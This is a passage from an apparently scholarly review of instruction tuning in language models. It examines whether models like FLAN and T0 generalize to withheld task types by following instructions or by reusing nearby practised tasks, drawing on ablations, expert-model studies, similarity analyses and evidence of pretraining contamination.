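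Training without instructions produced scores 18 points lower on average than training with them. The untuned LaMDA-PT averages about 38.5 on the same datasets with GPT-3's prompts, so training on dozens of tasks without instructions left the model roughly where it had started. FLAN's gain is therefore unlikely to have come from multi-task training alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the model trained without instructions, because the test was its first exposure to them, but a test without instructions would not have indicated which task to perform.

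Dataset names recovered about half of the loss. Such a label is a very short instruction, since it contains the word "translation" and the target language. On NLI, the model with dataset names even scored higher than FLAN, but Wei and colleagues trace most of that lead to the small CB dataset, where the model scored 83.9%. If it had matched FLAN's mean score on CB, its NLI average would have been 56.2, the same as FLAN's. Full-sentence instructions therefore made a large difference for question answering and translation but no clear difference for NLI, the task type people most often cite as evidence that models learn to follow instructions.

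The number of instruction wordings mattered less than Wei and colleagues had expected. They tuned with one, four and ten wordings per dataset. Adding wordings had a small effect with one dataset per cluster and no effect with four datasets. They had written ten wordings to keep the model from overfitting to any one, and they call the result striking.

Sanh and colleagues found a benefit from training on more prompt wordings per dataset. Tuning with one randomly chosen wording per dataset raised scores on withheld tasks well above those of the untuned model. Using every wording that kept the dataset's original task, an average of 5.7 per dataset, raised the median score further on 8 of the 11 test datasets and narrowed the spread between wordings on 7. This is modest evidence, since at least 8 of 11 medians would rise about one time in nine if each were equally likely to rise or fall. Adding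 the prompts that changed the original task, for an average of 8.03 per dataset, raised the median again on 9 datasets and narrowed the spread on 8.

The extra prompts in that last step change the task as well as the wording, for example by asking for a question that fits a given answer. When Longpre and colleagues left reversed tasks of this kind out of the Flan 2022 collection, zero-shot MMLU fell from 50.3% to 41.7%, while the score on practised tasks stayed at 73.8%. Reversal creates new tasks from old data, so this result belongs with those on the number of tasks. However, FLAN's ten wordings also included up to three reversed ones, and adding them had little effect, so the disagreement between FLAN and T0 remains unexplained.

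### Is reading a definition a learned skill?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They trained ten versions of the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct on the same tasks, each with a different kind of prompt, and then tested every version on every kind. A prompt could contain a task definition, solved examples, incorrect examples, explanations, or only a task identifier, which is a short string with the dataset's name and the task category, such as "rte_textual_entailment". The table shows ROUGE-L scores on the withheld task types for four of the ten versions, with a row for each trained model and a column for each kind of prompt used in testing.

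| Training prompt | Tested on identifier | Tested on definition | Tested on two examples | Tested on definition and two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The second column gives the scores of four models that had practised the same tasks and saw the same definitions at test time. The model trained on definitions scored 45.0, the one trained on identifiers 33.3 and the one trained on two examples 22.4. Practice on the tasks alone did not teach a T5 of this size to make full use of definitions, but training with definitions taught it much of that skill.

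Some ability to use a task description must come from pretraining, or from the few informative words in the identifiers and dataset names. The model trained on identifiers was trained without definitions, yet on unfamiliar tasks it scored 12 points higher with a definition than with an identifier. FLAN shows much the same pattern, with the model trained on dataset names scoring 46.6 when given instructions, compared with 55.2 for FLAN itself.

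Training on examples alone seems to have lowered the score, since 22.4 is well below 33.3. The model had probably learned to rely on examples for the task and the form of the answer, so it did poorly without them. Adding a definition to the two examples still raised its score from 49.3 to 52.3, even though it had never trained on definitions. This small gain suggests that the 22.4 partly reflects a missing answer format and not a complete inability to use the text.

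The same caution applies to the 45.0, because a definition often lists the allowed answers. On RTE, a model that doesn't understand entailment but has learned to find the "1" and "0" in the definition and pick one will score far better than a model that writes a sentence. The ablation does not show how much of the learned skill comes from reading the label set and how much from reading the rest of the definition.

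The reverse transfer was weak too. The model trained on definitions scored 36.4 when given two examples and no definition, compared with 49.3 for the model trained on two examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of training carries over to the other kind of prompt. The model trained on both handled almost every kind of prompt and lost only three points when given definitions alone. Adding material beyond two examples had little effect. With two incorrect examples added, the score stayed at 54.3, and explanations lowered it to 52.6.

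All the models had the same practised procedures available, so the nearby-task account cannot explain these results only by a procedure's resemblance to the test task. The prompt must also trigger that procedure. Under this account, training with definitions could teach a model which words go with which procedure. Under the stated-aim account, the same training teaches a model to work out from a definition what it is supposed to do. The results in the table fit both explanations.

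### Withheld categories and withheld tasks in known categories

For OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT, a family of base models similar to GPT-3. They scored the 30-billion-parameter version on their three levels of novelty: withheld categories, withheld tasks in known categories, and new items from practised tasks. With the limit on items per dataset that they adopted, the model scored 69.3 zero-shot on withheld tasks in question answering, a known category, and 87.6 zero-shot on new items from practised question-answering tasks. For summarization, the scores were 18.1 and 31.3. Some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets, but it suggests that training on other tasks in a category leaves a lot to learn about a particular dataset.

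Iyer and colleagues then raised the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024. Scores improved on both kinds of withheld task. Scores on tasks used in training stayed flat, even though the added tasks included more from their categories. The gain on withheld categories cannot come from other tasks in the same category, because training included none, but it could come from similar tasks that the scheme places in other categories.

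As the number of task categories used in training rose from 4 to 93, zero-shot scores on withheld tasks improved, but scores with five solved examples tended to fall. Iyer and colleagues point out that the first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so even the four-category model was a strong baseline.

The Flan 2022 collection divides tasks into only two groups, training tasks and withheld benchmarks. Iyer and colleagues place one of those benchmarks, MMLU, on their middle level. So the log-linear growth in MMLU scores that Longpre and colleagues report is not evidence about withheld task types in the strict sense.

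Both projects also found that the number of training tasks alone is a poor predictor of scores on withheld tasks. Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from their mixture. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplies most of the tasks, lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3% to 46.8%. Removing the part of T0's collection that FLAN lacked lowered it to 44.7%. OPT-IML, with 175 billion parameters and about 1,500 training tasks, averaged 53.2 on T0's zero-shot tests and a few others, while a version of T0 with 11 billion parameters and a few dozen training datasets averaged 53.8.

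Prompt format accounts for some of these differences. When Iyer and colleagues increased FLAN's share of the training data from 5% to 25%, the zero-shot score on withheld FLAN categories rose from 79.2 to 91.2, although the shares of the other sources changed too. The added data contained nothing from the withheld categories but had the same prompt style.

Scores sometimes depended on whether the model answered in the required format. On word analogies, a withheld category, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 17.2 from the instruction alone and 57.8 with five solved examples. Adding 0.5% dialogue data to the training lowered the instruction-only score to 10.4. Iyer and colleagues found from the outputs that the model had become worse at producing the required format, such as a single word. They warn that a low score on a category may not mean that a model lacks the ability being tested.

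Solved examples in the training prompts had mixed effects for a similar reason. In the Flan 2022 experiments, making as few as 5% of the training prompts few-shot could raise zero-shot scores considerably. In one version of OPT-IML, training with examples lowered the five-shot score on word analogies from 55.9 to 36.5. The cause may have been the marker between examples, since changing it at test time reversed much of the drop. If so, the model was relying partly on the prompt's format, not just working out the task from the examples.

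### How the training loss weighs prompts and responses

The usual loss ignores the tokens of the prompt. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested whether that is the best choice. Their loss gives the two parts separate weights:

L = −(1/N) [λₚ Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λᵣ Σ log p(response tokens)],

where *N* counts the tokens whose weight is not zero. Ordinary instruction tuning sets λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1. Setting both to 1 treats the data like any other text, as in pretraining. Chatterjee and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, on five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets, which came to 525 trained models.

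The ordinary setting never had the best average over five benchmarks, which included MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval, a test of whether outputs meet verifiable constraints. The best weights beat it by a relative average of 6.55%. The gain was under 5% in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and over 10% in the other six. The average overstates what a developer could expect, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks on which they report the gain.

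Some of the small gains may be noise. For Mistral-7B on the largest dataset, the best prompt weight was zero. With no weight on the prompt, changing λᵣ only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which leaves the ideal solution unchanged, so the 1.57% gain must come from gentler training or from chance. The larger gains are harder to attribute to noise. IFEval also favoured lower response weights than the tests of conversation did, which is suggestive. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that full weight on responses encourages a model to memorize response patterns. This would fit the nearby-task account, but they did not test it directly.

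They also measured sensitivity to prompt changes that keep the meaning, such as spelling errors and rewording. Ordinary tuning gave the least sensitive model in only one of 15 combinations, and it often made a model more sensitive than its base model. Lower response weights reduced sensitivity. If ordinary tuning mainly taught models to work out what a prompt asks for, it would be expected to make them less sensitive to these changes.

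The most surprising result was that training models to predict only the prompts, not the responses (λᵣ = 0), improved scores. With the largest dataset, a 150,000-item sample of Tülu 2, the trained models beat the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, which tests conversation. With the two smaller datasets, the improvement appeared mainly on IFEval. These gains are hard to explain if tuning works only by teaching procedures for producing answers. However, Tülu 2 draws partly on the Flan 2022 collection, where some prompts contain solved examples, so the prompts may have included answers.

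Chatterjee and colleagues did not withhold task types, so their study shows that the loss affects benchmark scores in general, but not whether the same loss weights would help on a task type the model has never practised. The study is relevant to the dispute about model size because even models with 1 to 8 billion parameters improved. The harm that Wei and colleagues saw at 8 billion parameters and below is therefore not inevitable in small models that predict the next word, though the base models in Chatterjee and colleagues' study are several years newer than LaMDA-PT.

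## How closely the withheld tasks resemble the training tasks

The more tasks a model trains on, the more likely one of them resembles the test task. Withholding a task type prevents this only if no similar task stays in the training data, and the FLAN and T0 teams disagreed about which tasks count as similar.

### Related tasks that stayed in training

For the NLI test, Wei and colleagues left paraphrase detection out of training but not story completion, and T0's developers did the reverse. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, they defend training on three paraphrase datasets by arguing that a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions, not just one. "Two dogs are running in a park" entails "Animals are outdoors", but the sentences do not mean the same. One of the team also read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailment pairs that were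 paraphrases. This is a good argument against the simplest kind of reuse, since a strict paraphrase detector would answer no to nearly every entailment pair. A looser rule, such as answering yes when two sentences share most of their content, could still transfer to NLI. T0's developers also cite an experiment in which training on QQP, a paraphrase dataset, before training on RTE lowered the RTE score. That is less relevant, because the model was then trained on RTE itself and had little need to reuse what it had learned from QQP.

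Sanh and colleagues are more doubtful about sentence completion. The SWAG paper presented its completion dataset as "commonsense inference" to supplement NLI, and one can read any prompt that breaks off mid-sentence as a completion task. Sanh and colleagues saw no clear answer and withheld the whole type.

Question answering is the hardest category to keep separate from the withheld tasks, since a question can be about anything. Every question in ReCoRD, for example, requires finding whom or what an expression refers to, which is coreference resolution. T0's developers did not train it on ReCoRD, but only because the dataset belongs to SuperGLUE, which they had set aside. They considered it impractical to search every dataset for coreference questions. The training data still included Quoref, whose subtitle describes its questions as "requiring coreferential reasoning".

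The table lists some of the relatives that remained.

| Withheld from T0 | Related datasets in T0's training | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | MRPC, QQP, PAWS | comparing the meaning of two texts |
| Sentence completion | Cosmos QA, Social IQa | picking the most plausible option about everyday events |
| Coreference resolution | Quoref | working out whom or what an expression refers to |
| Word sense disambiguation | MRPC, QQP, PAWS | deciding whether two texts share a meaning |

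The withheld tasks also overlap with the training tasks in format. *A Universal Discriminator for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2022) points out that all of T0's test tasks amount to selecting from a few options. The multiple-choice questions in T0's training do too. A list of datasets cannot establish whether T0 made use of any of these similar training tasks.

### One expert for each training prompt

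Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, tested how well a model generalizes after training on a single task. They used the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM and 36 of T0's training datasets, which come with 296 prompts, and trained a separate "expert" on each prompt. Each expert consists of the same frozen T5 plus its own trained adapter, a set of small extra layers with about 100 million parameters. They trained each expert on up to 50,000 examples from one dataset, all worded with the same prompt, or up to 10,000 if the task requires free text.

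One of the 296 prompts may have caused another leak between task types. It was written for PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, and is named "PAWS-ANLI GPT3". The name suggests that it presents paraphrase pairs in the wording Brown and colleagues used to test GPT-3 on ANLI, so T0 may have practised an NLI prompt without any NLI data.

Jang and colleagues had 296 experts and needed a way to choose one for each new task. They built a library of 100 training examples per expert and used an embedding model to turn each example into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content end up close together. For each withheld dataset, they drew 32 items without their labels, embedded them in the same way, and found the nearest library example to each. Each match counted as a vote for the expert trained on that example, and the expert with the most votes answered the whole dataset.

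The table compares the results with T0-3B, a model of the same size trained on all the tasks together. All figures are accuracy in percent. The last column gives the expert with the highest test accuracy on each dataset. Picking that expert requires the test labels.

| Dataset | Type | T0-3B | Cosmos QA expert | Difference | Retrieved expert | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI | 60.61 | 49.53 | −11.08 | 64.01 | 70.32 |
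| CB | NLI | 48.81 | 49.52 | +0.71 | 43.57 | 70.12 |
| ANLI, round 1 | NLI | 35.10 | 36.21 | +1.11 | 35.49 | 40.02 |
| ANLI, round 2 | NLI | 33.27 | 36.11 | +2.84 | 34.64 | 40.11 |
| ANLI, round 3 | NLI | 33.52 | 36.38 | +2.86 | 31.22 | 42.07 |
| COPA | sentence completion | 75.13 | 89.63 | +14.50 | 79.25 | 92.88 |
| HellaSwag | sentence completion | 27.18 | 43.77 | +16.59 | 34.60 | 55.00 |
| StoryCloze | sentence completion | 84.91 | 97.06 | +12.15 | 86.33 | 97.47 |
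| Winogrande | coreference | 50.91 | 56.65 | +5.74 | 61.60 | 64.40 |
| WSC | coreference | 65.00 | 57.02 | −7.98 | 62.21 | 65.77 |
| WiC | word sense | 51.27 | 49.01 | −2.26 | 52.97 | 58.90 |
| Mean | | 51.43 | 54.63 | +3.20 | 53.48 | 63.37 |

(The mean for retrieved experts is the published one. The eleven scores above it average 53.26.)

An expert model trained only on Cosmos QA, with one prompt wording, beat a model trained on all the training tasks. Jang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training tasks may matter more than their number. The individual scores support a narrower conclusion. The expert gained 43.24 points on the three sentence-completion datasets and lost 8.06 on the other eight combined, so its entire lead came from sentence completion. Cosmos QA consists of multiple-choice questions about what is plausible in short everyday stories, which is close to the tasks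 in COPA and StoryCloze. On RTE, where that training is of less obvious use, the expert did no better than chance. These results fit the prediction of the nearby-task account.

Only seven of the 296 experts beat T0-3B, and all seven were trained on one of three datasets of multiple-choice commonsense questions (Cosmos QA, Social IQa and DREAM). An expert picked at random averaged 43.66, while guessing would average about 41.7. Training on one arbitrary task therefore barely helps on a withheld type, so an advantage of using many tasks is that nobody needs to know in advance which one will be useful.

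Training on multiple-choice questions isn't enough by itself. Jang and colleagues also fully retrained the model on each of the 36 datasets with all its prompts, and the version trained on QuaRel, another multiple-choice dataset, had the lowest average. The form of the answer made a large difference. The Cosmos QA expert that wrote out the text of its chosen option averaged 54.66, while one that answered the same questions with a letter averaged 48.57. This may be because the evaluation ranks the options by probability, and an expert that writes out plausible answers has been trained to give the right ending a high probability. Some of the transfer could therefore come from a match between the training format and the scoring method.

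#### Picking winners on the test set

Jang and colleagues chose the Cosmos QA expert by ranking all 296 experts on the same eleven datasets shown in the table, so luck may have contributed to its lead. The fairer comparison is on 13 BIG-bench tasks that were not used to choose the expert. The expert averaged 48.13 on these tasks and T0-3B averaged 46.84, but the expert scored higher on only six.

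Selection affects the last column of the table more, because that column gives the highest of 296 scores for each dataset. If 296 models guessed at random on a balanced yes-or-no test of 300 items, the sample size used for ranking the experts, the best would be expected to score about 58%. The best expert on WiC scored 58.90. The calculation is rough, since each score averages several prompt wordings and related experts tend to make the same mistakes, both of which would make lucky scores less extreme. Luck probably explains little of the 92.88 on COPA, but 63.37 still overestimates what the right choice of expert could achieve on fresh data.

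T0's 11-billion-parameter version averaged 60.76 on the same datasets, well ahead of the Cosmos QA expert. Jang and colleagues did not train experts of that size, so it is unknown whether training on one well-chosen task would still beat training on the full mixture. They suggest that a larger model may lose less performance when many tasks share its parameters.

#### How well retrieval finds a useful task

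The library's retrieval method selected an expert from the right dataset for 280 of the 296 training prompts. For withheld datasets, the retrieved experts scored two points higher than T0-3B but ten points lower than the best experts, so the task nearest by embedding was often not the most useful one.

That two-point lead also depends on the embedding model. Jang and colleagues tried 13 general-purpose models and report the result from whichever did best on the test datasets. Of the other twelve, only one would have put retrieval ahead of T0-3B, and four did about as well as choosing an expert at random. An embedding model built from T0 did better than all 13, scoring 55.23. If that result isn't due to chance, an instruction-tuned model's internal representations may capture similarities between tasks that general-purpose embeddings don't.

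Jang and colleagues embedded each example in the library together with its answer options, such as "Yes" and "No". Retrieval using both the input text and the answer options gave an average score of 53.48, compared with 46.96 for the input text alone and 48.22 for the answer options alone. The answer format therefore predicted which expert would be useful at least as well as the subject matter did.

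Retrieval did worse on tasks without answer options. On eight withheld tasks that call for free text, such as writing haiku and simplifying sentences, retrieved experts averaged 32.61, compared with 37.98 for T0-3B. The best single expert on these tasks, which was trained to summarize dialogues, scored 44.81, but it scored nine points below T0-3B on the eleven datasets in the table.

#### Why question answering transfers so widely

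*Not All Tasks Are Born Equal* reports a similar result. Training on a few key tasks, mostly question answering, produced higher scores than training on all the tasks. Removing the key tasks lowered scores substantially, which shows that the other tasks could not make up for their loss.

This could support the nearby-task account if question answering is close to every other task. It could also support the stated-aim account, because question answering may be the best practice available in working out what a prompt asks for. In most other training tasks, the request stays the same from item to item. A model can classify thousands of film reviews without reading the instruction again, but it has to read each question to answer it. Neither study separates these explanations.

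#### Joining two practised instructions

Jang and colleagues also tested an instruction to summarize an English text and translate the summary into another language. mT0-3B, a multilingual relative of T0 trained on both summarization and translation, averaged 9.71 ROUGE-L over five target languages. In the paper's hand-picked Chinese and Korean examples, the model wrote an English summary but did not translate it.

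They compared it with a model made by merging two experts, one for summarization and one for translation. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the pretrained model and θ₁ and θ₂ for those of the two experts, the merged model has the parameters

θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀),

with both weights λ set to 1. It averaged 12.43, with large gains in Korean and Japanese and a loss in Chinese. The researchers chose which experts to merge, so the merged model did not have to work out from the instruction that it needed both skills. mT0-3B did have to, and carrying out one familiar half of a request is what reuse of a practised procedure would look like. Its translation into Korean and Japanese may simply have been poor, though, which is closer to the explanation that Jang and colleagues prefer.

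### Training on the most similar examples first

Jang and colleagues compared whole tasks, while a study by He and colleagues, who distrust the boundaries drawn between tasks, compared individual examples. They tuned Meta's base model LLaMA-2-7B and measured its performance on withheld tasks every ten training steps.

Most of the improvement on Super-NaturalInstructions came in the first ten steps, or 160 examples, when exact match and word-overlap scores rose from about 15 to over 35. The training set has 746 tasks, so by then the model had seen at most about a fifth of them. Those few examples are very unlikely to have included a close relative of each of the 119 test tasks. More likely, the model learned something general, and possibly quite shallow. The prompts used a dialogue layout that may have been unfamiliar to a base model, and a model scores lower on both metrics if it keeps writing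 after giving the right answer. This first jump would fit well with Kung and Peng's suggestion that tuning mainly teaches the form of the answer.

For the later experiments, He and colleagues needed a measure of similarity. They joined the instruction and answer of each example into one text and embedded it as a vector of 384 numbers. The distance between a training example *x* and a test example *t* is the negative cosine of the angle between their vectors:

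d(x, t) = −(x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖).

A training example's distance from the whole test set is a weighted sum of its average distance from all the test examples and its distance from the nearest one. He and colleagues chose this measure after comparing nine measures with the loss curves of the test tasks, partly because the smallest distance dropped at about the same points in training as the loss. A measure chosen because it follows the loss will appear to explain it, so experiments that use the measure to change the training are stronger evidence.

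In one experiment, researchers sorted about 29,000 training examples by distance from the test set. Test loss fell faster and further when the model trained on the nearest examples first than when it trained in random order. Training on the farthest examples first was worse than random order. The researchers concluded that early exposure to similar data greatly improves generalization.

However, the experiment changes how much weight each example gets as well as when the model sees it. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, followed a cosine schedule and shrank during training. If it shrank to zero, as such schedules usually do, the first tenth of the examples received about 20% of the total step size and the last tenth less than 0.2%. Farthest-first training put the most similar examples last, when the model could hardly learn from them. The result still suggests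 that similar examples are more useful than dissimilar ones, since otherwise giving them more weight would not help, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the timing matters.

He and colleagues then improved the ordering. Averages over a whole test set can hide the fact that some test examples have no close match, so their new procedure starts from each test example in turn:

1. For every test example, find the nearest training example.
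2. Put these training examples in the first group and remove them from the pool.
3. Repeat with the remaining pool to form the second group, and so on until it is empty.

Group one then contains the closest match for every test example, and later groups contain ever more distant ones. Nearest-first training again did best.

The most convincing comparison used this ordering on a pool of over a million examples. One model trained only on the farthest groups, while another switched from the farthest groups to the nearest halfway through training. Their losses were nearly the same until about step 950, when the second model switched to the nearest groups and its loss fell further. Both models had the same learning rate at every step, so the difference must come from the examples.

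#### What the similarity experiments leave open

These results come from an easier test of generalization than FLAN's or T0's. For the experiments on order, He and colleagues randomly divided 1,825 tasks into 1,600 for training and 225 for testing, without withholding whole task types. One of the test tasks is translating TED talks from Polish to Portuguese, and a random division would almost certainly leave other translation tasks in training, so it is not surprising that similar examples help.

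The embeddings also include the reference answers of the test examples. A training example may count as near a test example because the two share a topic, a style of instruction or just an answer, and the ordering does not show which. The outcome measured is loss, so it is unclear how many more answers became correct. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure lacks a strong theoretical basis and that they made only a few runs with a single 7-billion-parameter model.

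When the researchers trained a model on one task after another, the loss on certain test tasks dropped suddenly, as if the model had just been trained on a relevant task. These drops are weak evidence that the model reused what it had learned, because each test task had at most five test examples. For one task that classifies questions, the sudden drop disappeared when the researchers drew a different set of five.

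### From "similar data helps" to "the model only reuses"

He et al. describe zero-shot generalization as "a form of similarity-based generalization". Their experiments support the claim that similar training examples help more than others. The nearby-task account depends on the stronger claim that models would have little or no success on a withheld task without a similar training example.

Similar examples would help even a model that did work out the aim of each instruction, because they would teach it the subject's vocabulary, the expected length of an answer and the labelers' conventions. Improvement from similar examples therefore doesn't show that the model was only matching patterns before, just as a good translator who is new to patents will improve after reading a few translated ones. Testing whether a model only matches patterns would require measuring how much it achieves with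 dissimilar examples alone. According to He and colleagues, similar data lowered the loss "further", which implies that dissimilar data had already lowered it somewhat.

A model may also score higher on withheld tasks that resemble its training data because those tasks are easier than the ones that don't. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) gives an example in which difficulty changes but similarity doesn't. A model did well when asked which of two internet forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, English posts came from. When it was asked instead whether the posts were written before or after noon, its accuracy fell to chance, although the posts were just as similar to its pretraining data.

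Similarity mattered when difficulty was held constant. Yauney and colleagues translated the forum posts into other languages, a little at a time, and accuracy tended to fall as the text became less like the mostly English pretraining data. But across the different tasks of a BIG-bench subset, they found no statistically significant correlation between similarity and accuracy for any of their three models. Flan-T5, the only instruction-tuned model of the three, came closest. It scored higher on tasks whose word pairs were distributed more like those of the pretraining text (a rank correlation of 0.67), but this fell short of the strict significance threshold they used because they were testing many correlations.

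They also looked at single examples, which is what He and colleagues' claim is about. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and found that it did no better on test examples that had a close match in the tuning data. Every GLUE test example is fairly similar to some examples in the GLUE training set, and the remaining differences may be too small to affect performance, so this result does not directly refute the claim. But it counts against treating embedding similarity as a general explanation of which items a model gets right. He and colleagues cite this study as evidence that performance consistently improves with similarity, but that held only in its translation experiments.

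The different measures of similarity did not correlate significantly with one another, so two researchers could each use a reasonable measure and still disagree about which training tasks are similar to a withheld task. *LMD3* (2024) is more optimistic and argues that the right measure can explain a significant part of the variation in performance. Yauney and colleagues leave that possibility open.

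Embeddings are poorly suited to settling the dispute about instructions because they mostly reflect a text's topic. A request to translate a hotel review and a request to say whether the review is positive share nearly all their words and probably have similar embeddings, though they require different procedures. Two NLI items, one about contract law and one about penguins, may be far apart even though they require the same procedure. The nearby-task account concerns similarity of procedure, so a weak correlation with embedding distance does not refute it, and a strong one would not confirm it. Better tests need training tasks deliberately chosen to be related or unrelated to the withheld ones, or artificial tasks whose similarity the experimenter sets in advance.

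### One test set may not predict another

Results can differ so much between datasets of the same task type that "the model generalizes to NLI" is a somewhat vague claim. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models on one large NLI dataset, either SNLI or MNLI, and tested them on seven others. They used only 32 to 128 training examples at a time and removed the "neither" items, so guessing scores 50%.

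After training on 128 examples from SNLI, the largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS. It would appear to transfer well if tested only on MNLI, and not at all if tested only on PAWS. Which model generalizes better also depends on the test set. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored about the same as OPT on MNLI, at 84.1%, but 20 points higher on PAWS and 16 points lower on SciTail, which comes from science exam questions.

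Better models tend to score higher everywhere, so Boglioni and colleagues removed that effect. At each checkpoint during training, they predicted the score on a new dataset from the score on the familiar one and kept the residual:

e = (actual score on the new dataset) − (score predicted from the familiar dataset).

The residuals for some pairs of new datasets rose and fell together, while those for other pairs moved in opposite directions. The same pair could move together in one model and in opposite directions in another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models.

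The study covers only NLI, and it tests new datasets of a task type the model was trained on, not withheld types. It is relevant to FLAN and T0 because those experiments had only a few test sets for each withheld type, and T0 had just one for word sense disambiguation. If results vary this much on a task type the model was trained on, there is little reason to expect a few datasets to represent a type it was not trained on.

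PAWS again raises the problem of task boundaries. Boglioni and colleagues classify it as an NLI dataset, while Sanh and colleagues classify it as paraphrase detection and trained T0 on it. By the first classification, T0 had been trained on NLI after all. The OPT result somewhat supports Sanh and colleagues, since a model that had learned to recognize entailment in SNLI could not apply that skill to PAWS. OLMo 2 did better, but it may already have learned to compare such sentences from the FLAN data in its mid-training.

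## What the models could do before instruction tuning

Leaving a task type out of the tuning data does not make it new to the model, because the pretraining data covers a large part of the web, including pages where people do that task. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* credits Radford and colleagues (2019) with the view that a model learns tasks implicitly as it learns to predict text, for instance by learning the form of question answering from forum threads. T0's developers suspected that much of this learning is explicit, since web text contains exercises with answers. They hypothesized that such material "plays a large role in zero-shot generalization".

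"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" reports a search for copied test items in T5's pretraining text. The search found matches for only 6 of 1,000 ANLI hypotheses and none of Winogrande's 1,767 items, which makes memorized answers unlikely on those datasets. It does not test whether the base model learned NLI during pretraining, because the model could have practised on other sentences.

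### Datasets released before and after the training data

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) use the term to mean that a model's pretraining data contain training examples of a supposedly new task. Many developers do not publish their pretraining data, so Li and Flanigan compared when a dataset was released with when the model's developers collected its training data. A model normally cannot have trained on a dataset released after that collection.

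One study tested 12 models, including five versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was released before collection of the model's training data ended. In the other 56, it was released afterward. Models beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label, more often on the older datasets, both zero-shot and few-shot, and both differences were significant at the 99% level. On classification tasks with no possibility of contamination, models rarely beat the baseline by a significant margin.

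From GPT-3 davinci-001 to davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. Li and Flanigan infer that OpenAI's tuning was specific to certain older datasets. A model that had become better at understanding instructions in general would probably have improved on both groups.

The newer datasets might simply be harder. Li and Flanigan checked this with models fine-tuned on each dataset, and found no relation between accuracy and release date (R² = 0.001). This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because fine-tuned models learn what the labels mean from labelled examples, while zero-shot models have to infer it from the prompt. Several of the newer datasets also come from specialist fields, such as NLI4Wills, which is about legal wills. A dataset's release date also doesn't show whether a model has practised the task type. NLI4Wills appeared in 2022,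 but NLI is much older, so a model could have practised NLI without having seen that dataset.

Li and Flanigan also searched the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's data included 33 examples of the RTE task, and its RTE score was 10.6% above LLaMA's. Scores rose in all five cases where the search found more than one example of the task, and in only 4 of the 18 where it found none. The pattern is striking for so few examples, although the largest gain (24.2%, for Alpaca on CREPE) came where the search found none.

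Their last piece of evidence is weaker. On Spider, where a model turns questions into database queries, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with the number of outputs identical to the dataset's own answers. They treat identical outputs as a sign of memorization. But there are often only a few natural ways to write a correct query, so a better model would produce more identical ones even if it had never seen the dataset.

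Some developers now deliberately include task practice in pretraining. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, note that instruction tuning during pretraining is becoming common, and cite *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024). A model trained on the test task, for example by practising thousands of multiple-choice questions, may do better on a multiple-choice test even if it has never seen the test items. OLMo 2 has had this kind of practice because its mid-training included FLAN data, so comparing it with a tuned version of itself would underestimate the effect of instruction tuning.

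### Base models given solved examples

If tuning only draws out skills that a base model already has, the base model should succeed on the same tasks with some other kind of help. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by giving base models solved examples. They tuned 90 models in all, starting from Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). For the main comparison, they tuned models on 20,000 items from 37 of FLAN's datasets and tested them zero-shot.

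They also trained a model called SampleGen to write two solved examples of a task before answering. SampleGen's answers might not depend on its examples, so they gave the examples to the untuned base model too. If the examples improved the base model's performance, SampleGen must have identified the task well enough to demonstrate it.

The table gives average scores for Llama-2 13B in percentage points above chance, calculated from the published results. The practised datasets (MNLI, SNLI, BoolQ and Winogrande) were in the tuning data. The related datasets (QNLI, StoryCloze and WSC273) were not, but their task types were. The six outside tasks belong to none of the task types in the tuning data, according to FLAN's classification.

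| Model and prompt | Practised | Related | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | −2.4 | 0.6 | −6.1 |
| Base, solved examples from the dataset | 7.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Base, examples written by SampleGen | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Tuned on FLAN data, no examples | 33.5 | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| SampleGen, no examples | 36.0 | 17.2 | 8.5 |

On datasets it had trained on, the FLAN-tuned model scored far higher than the base model did when given solved examples. Its lead was small on related datasets, and it was slightly behind on task types outside its training. Nearly all of its gain on those task types came from two tasks, GSM8K (maths word problems) and SocialIQA (questions about social situations). On the other four tasks, it averaged less than one point above chance, and the base model with examples did only a little better.

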